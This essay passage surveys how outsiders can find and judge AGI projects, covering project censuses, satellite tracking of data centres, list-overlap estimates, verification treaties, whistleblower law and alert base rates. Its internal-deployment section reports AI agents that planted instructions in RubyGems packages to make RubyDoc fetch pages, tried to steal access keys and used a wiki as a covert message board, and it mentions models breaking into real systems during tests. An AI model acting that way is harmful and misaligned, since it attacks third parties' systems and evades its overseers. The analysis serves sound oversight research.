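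Supporters can reply that a fair chance of discovery is enough for deterrence, just as a chance of about one in four was enough for the promise to hold in the earlier example. A government might well hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project if it thought a rival had a 50% chance of finding and wrecking it. A state could also start with mild sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and wait for better evidence before going further. Corrupting a training run by mistake is much less serious than bombing a city by mistake.

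This addresses the problem of missed projects better than the problem of false alarms. The victim of a mistaken attack doesn't know that it was a mistake, and may retaliate. It may not know who attacked, just as Hugging Face didn't at first. If something similar had happened to a Chinese laboratory while both governments were expecting sabotage, it could easily have looked like the start of a conflict.

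## Finding projects from public information

Nobody can warn, reassure or deter a builder without knowing that it exists. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, tried in 2017 and again in 2020 to find every AGI project in the world using only public information. Its surveys are too old to serve as a list of today's builders, but they show how such a search works and which projects it tends to miss.

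### Two attempts at a complete list

Seth Baum, GCRI's director, carried out the first search. According to GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, he went through 11 technical surveys of the field, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists. He also searched Google and Google Scholar and followed up the leads. He found 45 projects in 30 countries and recorded each project's type of institution, the countries involved, its size, whether it published its code, any military connections, what the builders said they wanted AGI for, and how far they engaged with safety.

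Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects in 37 countries. This is the survey that Rendall and colleagues cite.

Nearly all of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching. The new list had 39 projects that the old one lacked. Crunchbase (a database of companies and their investors) supplied 14 of them, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) supplied 11, and readers of the first survey supplied one. By comparing founding dates with archived websites, Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so Baum had missed at least 25. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects stopped and 15 started.

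Baum found 20 of the 21 projects at academic institutions but only 11 of the 32 at private companies, as one might expect from a search that relied on a journal and conference proceedings. His list made AGI research look slightly more academic than commercial, when commercial projects outnumbered academic ones by nearly two to one. Nearly all the projects he missed were small. The second survey found only one medium-sized project that he had missed, and none with more than about 30 full-time staff.

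The counts also depend on what qualifies as an AGI project. The 2020 survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. It therefore included OpenAI and DeepMind but not Google Brain, which worked mainly on narrow systems and which Google later merged with DeepMind. The survey also excluded 39 organisations that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. Some may have used the term to attract attention. A builder's stated aim was a useful test, but relying on it could miss relevant groups and include others that were not really working on AGI.

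In hindsight, the survey did fairly well for the effort it took. Three authors and four research assistants collected most of the data in about four months. The four largest projects they found were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Anyone following only those four would have been watching two of the most important builders of 2026. But the seven attributes gave little reason to expect that OpenAI would soon matter so much more than the Human Brain Project.

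### Who keeps a list now

GCRI does not seem to have published a third survey. The best-maintained list is *AI companies*, a database of companies' revenue, funding, staff, users and spending on compute. It is run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on the growth of AI. Epoch AI has no formal rule for choosing companies, but it favours those that have models near the frontier or are commercially important. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) counted seven companies in the September 2025 edition. The database still leaves out the Chinese company Alibaba for lack of data, although Epoch AI considers it of high interest. It has no fields for a builder's aims or attitude to safety, both of which GCRI recorded.

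A list of companies that have said they intend to build AGI or superintelligence would be closer to what a watcher needs. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* has one, but it gives GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's model, so it is well over a year out of date. Investors keep more current lists for their own purposes. Newcomer's *The AI 100*, from November 2026, ranks the most promising private AI companies, which excludes Google and Meta, and only 9% of those it ranks are research-heavy companies that build models.

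Nobody appears to maintain a full census like the one GCRI attempted. Anyone monitoring the field in December 2026 would have to assemble one from lists like these and would find some parts of the field much better documented than others.

### The field at the end of 2026

The frontier developers are the easiest to identify. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. Their scale would now be very difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

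Open-weight developers publish models that other people can alter. One of them, Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on this index. The lag may be different for other kinds of work. The estimate also excludes unreleased models, so open-weight developers are probably further behind what OpenAI or Anthropic uses internally.

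By this estimate, if a closed model shows a dangerous new skill at hacking, watchers can expect a model with similar skill to be available for anyone to download and alter roughly half a year later. They might have less time if an open-weight developer makes an unexpected advance, or more if such developers stop publishing their best models.

The newest group is research start-ups, which investors call "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 such companies founded within two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and has raised about $8 billion to build safe superintelligence. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to look for ways to train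 and run models with less data and compute. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, raised a similar sum for AMI Labs, which is working on systems that understand the physical world.

Only some of these companies are outside builders. Others have different goals. Periodic Labs, for instance, wants to automate scientific research, and Humans& wants to help people collaborate. The group still deserves attention because its members are more likely than the frontier developers to try a different approach. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* notes that many top researchers think today's language models will never match human intelligence, though the leading companies disagree. If those researchers are right, the first human-level system could come from a little-known company.

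The 2020 survey may still be the best guide to academic and brain-inspired groups. It counted 15 academic projects, down from 21 in 2017, mainly because project leaders had moved to other work. It also included brain-inspired projects outside academia, such as those at the company Numenta and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit in Tokyo. Because the survey is old, a watcher would have to check which projects are still active and whether new ones have started. The lack of current information is more serious than the projects' small size suggests because, as Byrnes argues, the most dangerous system may copy the brain's learning methods.

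State programmes are the hardest group to assess. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects wholly inside government institutions, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and both largely academic. Nine of the 72 projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research. The researchers found no public evidence of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they did not look for secret programmes. Their findings also predate ChatGPT and the huge investments that followed, so they are weak evidence about what governments are doing in 2026.

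### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes buildings full of specialised chips, and outsiders can often see these buildings from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find them. They start with news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then search satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has many large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

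The cooling equipment gives a clue to how much computing goes on inside, because the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI estimates how much heat one cooling unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

computer power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the answer by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need gives the number of chips.

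The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. But Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

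Permits can show what a company plans to build next. Backup generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the owner and the number of buildings planned. Plans can change, but satellite images show whether construction has started. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats these images as an independent check on permits and company statements, though its author had worked on Epoch AI's project and so was not a neutral judge of the method.

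Coverage has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that 13 American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with about 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. So between about a fifth and 70% of the world's AI compute is probably at sites that Epoch AI has not listed.

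Many of these sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, but a site that size can still hold many chips. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW, with computing power equal to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the same ratio, a 90 MW site would have the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI may also miss sites where local authorities don't post permits online. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips, but the method can't measure them well because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

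Even a complete map of data centres would not identify all the builders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the contracts are often secret. Satellite photographs would not reveal a new builder renting part of a known site, or a team that had found a learning method needing only modest compute. Flapping Airplanes is looking for such a method.

Tracking compute is better suited to checking claims about large rivals. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. One site doesn't show how much capacity China has in total, but reliable estimates for many sites could make it harder to invent an AI version of the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians wrongly claimed in the late 1950s.

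### Publications and code

Papers and published code can reveal small teams without a data centre or investors. The smallest projects in the 2020 survey each seemed to be one person's hobby, and GitHub was a good place to find them. Unlike a photograph of a building, papers and code can also show how a system works.

Public searches work badly for finding projects that have a commercial reason to keep quiet. In 2020, 33 of the 72 projects had published at least some of their AGI code, five offered it on request, and 34 did neither. Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the neolabs had published code, often just a research demonstration. A search of published code would therefore miss more than half of the 2020 projects and nearly half of the neolabs, and for the rest it might find only an unimportant part of what they were building.

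Searching for the term "AGI" might miss some projects. Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes the term, as Aguirre points out, and a less famous company whose founder felt the same way might not use it. A group copying the brain's cortex might describe its work purely as neuroscience.

GCRI also searched mainly in English. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* ("Without a product and without revenue") quotes an AI consultant who sees a wave of Israeli research labs. He says they are smaller than foreign labs and more inclined to develop something they can show to customers. Some of these labs may have nothing to do with AGI, but someone who reads only English might never find out which ones.

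### Hiring and funding

A new company usually needs money and staff before it has anything to publish. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 with no product. Anyone reading the financial news could have added both to a watch list almost immediately, but learning what they were building would have been much harder. Mint quotes Sutskever as saying only that he had promising ideas and wanted to investigate them.

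Watchers can also track when well-known researchers change employers. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her to Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in 2025. Several of the company's leaders have since left, one for Meta and two for OpenAI. Tracking such moves is an easy way to notice that a project has started or that an existing one is in trouble, but it misses talented people who have never worked for a famous company.

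Job advertisements give more detail about a builder's plans. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the openings at leading developers in March 2026. OpenAI had 21 related to making its own chips, while Anthropic had none. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds highly realistic environments for training agents on long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to work on reinforcement learning with simulators and with self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself. Advertisements like these would be useful to anyone worried that agents will pick up unintended goals in training.

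Job postings are a poor guide to how much effort a company is putting into each activity. Research made up only 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but those figures cover the jobs the companies were trying to fill, not their existing staff. A single advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI archives job postings every day, but only from these two companies, which are already among the most closely watched in the world.

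Funding records miss projects that don't need outside investors, such as a team inside Google, a university group funded by ordinary grants, or a rich person's private laboratory. Job advertisements miss a team that recruits its friends. A large state programme could stay out of both by using public money and moving staff from existing institutes, though it might still need a data centre visible in satellite images.

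### Estimating what a list misses

Comparing two lists that miss different projects can help estimate how many projects are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one watcher compiles a list of 40 projects and another, working separately, compiles a list of 30. They compare their lists and find 20 projects in common. The first watcher has found 20 of the second watcher's 30, or two-thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all projects, the first watcher has probably found about two-thirds of those too, so there are about 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60. In general, if the lists contain *A* and *B* projects and share *m*, the estimated total is

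*A* × *B* / *m*,

which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different projects, so about 10 are on neither.

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not on the first list | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

This assumes that being on one list makes a project no more or less likely to be on the other. That is rarely true of real projects, because a company with famous founders and a billion dollars is easy for both watchers to find. Suppose there are 75 projects, 25 conspicuous and 50 quiet. Each watcher finds 20 of the conspicuous ones, and 16 of these are on both lists. Of the quiet ones, the first watcher finds 20 and the second finds 10, with four in common. The lists again contain 40 and 30 projects and share 20, so the formula still gives 60. But 25 projects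 are missing from both lists, not the 10 that the formula implies, and 24 of them are quiet.

Some projects may have no chance of appearing on any list, perhaps because their builders publish nothing, hire privately and hide their work. If there were another 15 of these, the true total would be 90, but the estimate would still be 60, because the overlap between two public lists can only help to count projects that could have been found in public. If some projects avoid every list, 60 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

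The estimate can also be too high. If one watcher reads only academic journals and the other reads only investment news, their lists will overlap very little even if each is nearly complete for its own part of the field. With an overlap of five instead of 20, the formula would give 240 projects. Failing to recognize the same project on both lists also raises the estimate. The 2017 survey listed OpenCog as CogPrime, and two watchers who used different names for it might count it as two projects. If they missed two such matches, the overlap would fall from 20 to 18 and the estimate would rise from 60 to about 67. The best lists for this purpose cover the same kinds of project over the same period but come from separate searches, so a little duplicated work is worthwhile.

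The formula is misleading when the searches are not separate, as GCRI's surveys show. The 2020 survey used Baum's original list of 45 projects as a source, so the 70 projects it found to have been active in 2017 included all 45. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 45 × 70 / 45 = 70, which would mean that the second search missed nothing.

Fitzgerald and colleagues used website launch dates to estimate some of the projects they had missed. Six of the 70 projects had launched their websites only after 2017, so Baum's survey that year could not have found them. Some may have kept quiet deliberately, and others may have been slow to set up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects might be active but not yet visible in 2020. This is probably too low, because they could count only the projects that eventually went public. Both surveys would have missed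 a team that worked in private and then gave up, or that was still working in private in 2020.

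## Projects that are hidden

A hidden project could be a secret government programme with thousands of staff, a known company's use of a model that outsiders have never seen, or a small team working on ordinary hardware with a new method. Each calls for different evidence. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but they can't show which model a company is running in an old one, or find six people with a few chips in a rented office.

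### What verification researchers propose

Most research on finding hidden AI work comes from people who design international agreements and assume that governments will do the searching. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that countries could use to check on each other if they had agreed to halt dangerous AI research.

Eight of them deal with covert projects. Besides whistleblowers, these include intelligence work on known suspects, searches for unknown ones, interviews with researchers, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, which might have to accept resident auditors or let software screen their code for forbidden research. Five more are used to check what declared chips are doing, for instance by looking for unfamiliar methods in the code of large training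 runs. The remaining three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading, so they help prevent hidden projects but don't detect them.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and automated checks to work best on declared organisations. This ranking is informal because no such agreement exists to test it on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by their source of evidence. Some evidence would come from security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. The rest would come from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but the hardware needs a lot more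 research. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their fairly hopeful conclusions don't extend to small teams.

| Hidden work | Where evidence is likely to be | Methods that suit it best |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state programme | Staff, chip purchases, buildings, electricity | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, satellite images |
| Internal deployment at a known company | The company's own records, and damage to other people's systems | Resident auditors, code review, whistleblowers |
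| Small team with a new method | Research papers, hiring, talk among colleagues | Reading the literature, interviews |

Of these methods, a private community can use reading, voluntary interviews and support for people who want to report something.

### Secret state programmes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort, because such an effort needs scarce people and many chips. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If a government recruited fifty of those few hundred, their colleagues would wonder where they had gone. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb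 project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

The chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 MW, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW. Anyone looking for unexplained demand on that scale would therefore have a manageable number of known sites to rule out.

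Sales records provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite 2025 figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. One per cent of that last group, about 34,000 chips, would be enough for a serious project. If those chips were H100s in a single building, though, they would draw about 44 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a facility above about 10 MW, so satellite images might still reveal a secret programme that could not be found through sales records.

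Hidden projects become harder to find as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 100 in a little over four. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing power will be the first part of enforcement to fail, well before governments lose the ability to track new chips or supervise declared sites. However, the decline in computing needs applies to a fixed level of ability. A state trying to get ahead of everyone else would probably still want as many chips as it could get.

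Inspecting a suspicious site may be harder than spotting it. The draft agreement would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after an executive council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The treaty banning chemical weapons has stricter terms, which give countries no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no country has ever demanded one.

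#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The history of secret weapons programmes gives less reason for confidence. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no system of inspections, and the country then ran the secret programme mentioned earlier. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which also did civilian work on vaccines and medicines.

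Western governments did have clues. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found this plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more of the programme.

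Biopreparat was a very large project, and it stayed mostly hidden for about 17 years from intelligence services that were looking for it. AI projects should be easier to detect in some ways, because they need tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and needs no equipment as distinctive. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the chips are for, just as an image of Biopreparat's buildings didn't show what was growing inside them. I expect a determined government would learn that a large AI facility existed but have much more trouble proving what it did.

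The Soviet case supports Scher's view that insiders are the best source on covert projects, but it also suggests that they may speak far too late. A defector who arrives after 17 years can still help dismantle a weapons programme, but probably can't help much if a rival built a human-level system two years earlier.

### Small teams

Scher and colleagues are much less hopeful about small projects, which "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". They mean teams pursuing an alternative to today's methods, the kind of project Byrnes fears most.

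Developing a new idea can take very little computing power. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett which found that about half of the improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, which a start-up or a rich enthusiast could easily afford. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

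Researchers at the leading companies report that many ideas work in a small experiment and fail in a larger one, so a team usually has to rent or buy more chips to find out whether its idea is important. That gives outsiders another chance to notice the project. Under an international agreement, inspectors could examine large training runs for methods they hadn't seen before. Without one, a cloud company might realise that a customer was doing something unusual, but would have no particular reason to tell anybody. And if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need only modest compute, the team might never have to rent a large cluster.

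Researchers and their ideas may also reveal a hidden project. Scher points out that people who continue forbidden research for ideological reasons may publish it or hold events, so reading the open literature could expose some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. A private community might do this about as well as a government, because its members know the field and hear the gossip. However, it should be careful about treating silence as evidence, because a neuroscientist who suddenly stops publishing may have joined a secret AGI project but is much more likely to have changed careers, started a company or had a child.

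### Internal deployment

With internal deployment, outsiders know who the builder is but don't know about its best model. They couldn't have tested the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, or read about it in a product announcement.

The most direct remedy is to place outside auditors in the company. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and Scher proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers. A cheaper option would be to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. This would probably deter ordinary managers from lying, though Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Testing a company's models for unexplained jumps in ability could also help, if the testers know which models exist and can access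 them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators. Where there are none, outsiders get their information from company disclosures, employees' revelations, and incidents in which internal models affect other people's computers.

#### The attack on RubyGems

On 11 and 12 May 2026, RubyGems, which hosts software packages for the programming language Ruby, received more than 2,000 suspicious packages and had to stop registering new users for four days. Security companies could see that the packages were collecting documents from British council websites, but couldn't tell why anyone would go to so much trouble for information that was already public.

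Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that the packages came from OpenAI's own agents. They analyzed only the packages, which were public, but also talked to the people who run RubyGems and a related service, RubyDoc. RubyDoc automatically prepares documentation for each package uploaded to RubyGems. The agents had put instructions in the packages that made RubyDoc's servers fetch web pages for them. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* describes the result as a makeshift web browser, which the agents used for test tasks such as filling in spreadsheets.

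The agents also tried to steal other users' access keys through a flaw that came to light only in July. RubyGems told the investigators it had found no evidence that anyone had successfully used the flaw, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, but the investigators couldn't rule it out.

Several pieces of evidence pointed to OpenAI. A detection program rated a sample of the packages as entirely AI-generated, which suggests that an AI system wrote them but not whose. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, which points more specifically to OpenAI, although an impostor could have added the letters. A week earlier, three of the same investigators had helped show that agents were using a little-known German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The RubyGems agents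 fetched documents in the same way, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that they opened 49 of the same files. The programmer Simon Willison found this resemblance the most convincing evidence, and it seems much harder to fake than a name.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, saying they did so "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The tasks may well have been benign, but the agents' attempt to steal access keys was not.

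People in the RubyGems community told the investigators that OpenAI had never informed them it was responsible for the attack. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The public evidence doesn't show which is correct. If OpenAI didn't know, its disclosures were incomplete because its monitoring was poor, and even a perfectly honest company with the same monitoring would have failed to inform outsiders.

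The case is encouraging for small groups, because Kitts and a few colleagues identified an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, without any access to the company. Redwood Research did have access and could see the agents' reasoning, which Kitts and colleagues never saw, but it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left earlier training incidents outside the scope of its investigation. Because Kitts and colleagues worked from public traces, they could follow any evidence they found. Their discovery also gave other victims a reason to check their own systems. Willison reports that the Wikimedia Foundation did so and found unauthorised edits, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool.

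It was also an unusually easy case, because the agents left behind thousands of public files, many with the company's initials in their names. A model that stays on its maker's own network leaves no comparable public evidence. Even here, investigators couldn't determine from the packages how capable the model was or why the agents chose this method. Some incidents are also so rare that only the company is likely to find them. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500.

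### Whistleblowers

Someone inside a project can explain its purpose, which outsiders can't learn from packages and satellite images. In December 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Joshua Fox proposed that AGI researchers sign a pledge to fight unsafe AGI development. Signatories would first raise the danger within their own organisation, then work with outside allies or go to the public if necessary.

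Fox cared more about how the leaks affected managers than about the leaks themselves. If managers couldn't trust their researchers to keep a secret, they would have to restrict access to files and turn away good candidates, which would slow the project. He thought this had already happened to the intelligence agencies after Snowden.

The most damaging reply was that employers would avoid hiring anyone who had signed the pledge. If a third of qualified researchers worry about safety and two-thirds of those sign, an employer that rejects signers would be choosing from a pool in which one researcher in seven is worried, down from one in three. A secret project would then have fewer people who might leak or argue for caution from within. Losing the internal critics could be serious, because internal warnings sometimes work. A commenter gave the example of the Manhattan Project's own check on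 whether a test might ignite the atmosphere.

Others doubted that people could predict how brave they would be years later, and compared the pledge to a vow of abstinence. Exposure might also make a government hurry and hide its work better. Fox himself saw a conflict between the pledge and Yudkowsky's wish to keep MIRI's designs secret. A general habit of leaking might expose careful projects along with careless ones.

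One commenter suggested that people without technical skills could instead promise money to anyone who suffered for exposing a dangerous project. This seems better than the pledge. It doesn't ask potential whistleblowers to identify themselves in advance, so employers can't screen them out, and it addresses one of the main reasons people keep quiet. A small community could also carry it out.

The chance that a whistleblower will expose a hidden project depends heavily on the project's size. If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of speaking out in a given year, a project with 5,000 people has a 99% chance of at least one leak that year. With 500 people the chance is 39%, and with 20 it is 2%. The Soviet programme suggests that the rate can be far lower. If it had 30,000 staff for 17 years and Pasechnik was the only one to give it away, the rate was about one leak per 500,000 person-years.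 At that rate, a project with 5,000 people would have about a 1% chance of a leak each year. An engineer in California, who can quickly move to a rival company, is presumably much more likely to talk than a Soviet scientist was. Since these two rates give chances of 99% and 1% for a project of the same size, size is a poor guide to the chance of a leak unless one also knows what would happen to someone who talked.

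AI could also reduce the number of insiders. Scher expects that AI systems may eventually do most AI research, and that a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any human experts. Fewer people would know about the project, and the AI systems that replaced the experts might not report it.

#### Legal protection in 2026

The strongest American law specifically about AI is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally.

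The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see something alarming may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to act, but not to reports made to a journalist or an outside researcher. Someone who followed Fox's pledge to the point of telling the public would therefore need other protection. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

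Money can also encourage people to come forward. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The scheme covers breaches of securities law, so it would apply to a hidden AI project only if the company had also broken that law, for example by misleading its investors. Scher suggests a similar scheme for secret AI work.

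In a secret government programme, American officials with security clearances can take concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but the law doesn't protect them if they give classified information to the press. The draft agreement on superintelligence would go much further than any existing law. It would protect suppliers and family members as well as staff, cancel secrecy contracts that prevented reporting, and require countries to offer asylum.

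### How often an alarm is right

Insiders can also be wrong, or lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Inspectors found none, and he later admitted he had made them up. A government hearing both men's stories for the first time might have found Curveball as credible as Pasechnik.

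False alarms are a bigger problem with hidden projects than with careless ones, because hidden projects are presumably rarer. Suppose that 1% of the organisations under suspicion are really hiding a dangerous project. A watcher's method raises an alert for 80% of those, and for 5% of the innocent ones. The chance that an alert is right is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.008 / 0.0575,

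or about 14%. Out of 1,000 organisations, ten have something to hide and the method catches eight of them, but it also accuses about 50 of the 990 that don't.

A more sensitive method would barely help, because even if it caught all ten hidden projects, only 17% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms is much more effective. With detection still at 80%, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% would make half of the alerts correct. The results also depend heavily on the share of organisations that are hiding a project. With the original method, 64% of alerts would be correct if one organisation in ten were hiding one, but less than 2% would be if only one in 1,000 were.

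The easiest way to cut false alarms is usually to check again by another method. If a second method is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, an organisation that sets off both alarms has a 72% chance of hiding something. However, requiring both alarms catches only six or seven of the ten hidden projects. The second source also has to be independent of the first, which is one reason to value the variety in Baker and colleagues' list. An unexplained purchase of chips can support an insider's account, but two news stories based on the same insider count as one piece of evidence.

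A watcher who published every alert from the first method alone would publish about six false alerts for every correct one, and people would soon stop listening. The method would also miss about two organisations with hidden projects among the 940 or so it didn't flag.

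## Judging a design from outside without rebuilding it

Outsiders have four ways to judge how dangerous a design is without building a copy, which would cost about as much as the original and carry many of the same risks. They can read what the builder publishes, test the models it has released, ask for access to models it hasn't released, and investigate when something goes wrong. Anyone can read documents or test a public model. Testing an unreleased model requires the builder's permission, and a thorough investigation usually does too, so the builder can set conditions.

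### Published documents

Frontier developers usually publish a report on each major model and a safety framework, which describes the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. These documents show what the company has promised, and comparing old and new versions shows when those promises changed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers found, without needing inside access, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a danger limit.

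A company's documents can't show whether its staff follow them. Some frameworks also commit companies to very little. The reviewers found no procedure in xAI's framework linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so the company could release a model that breached a threshold without breaking its own rules.

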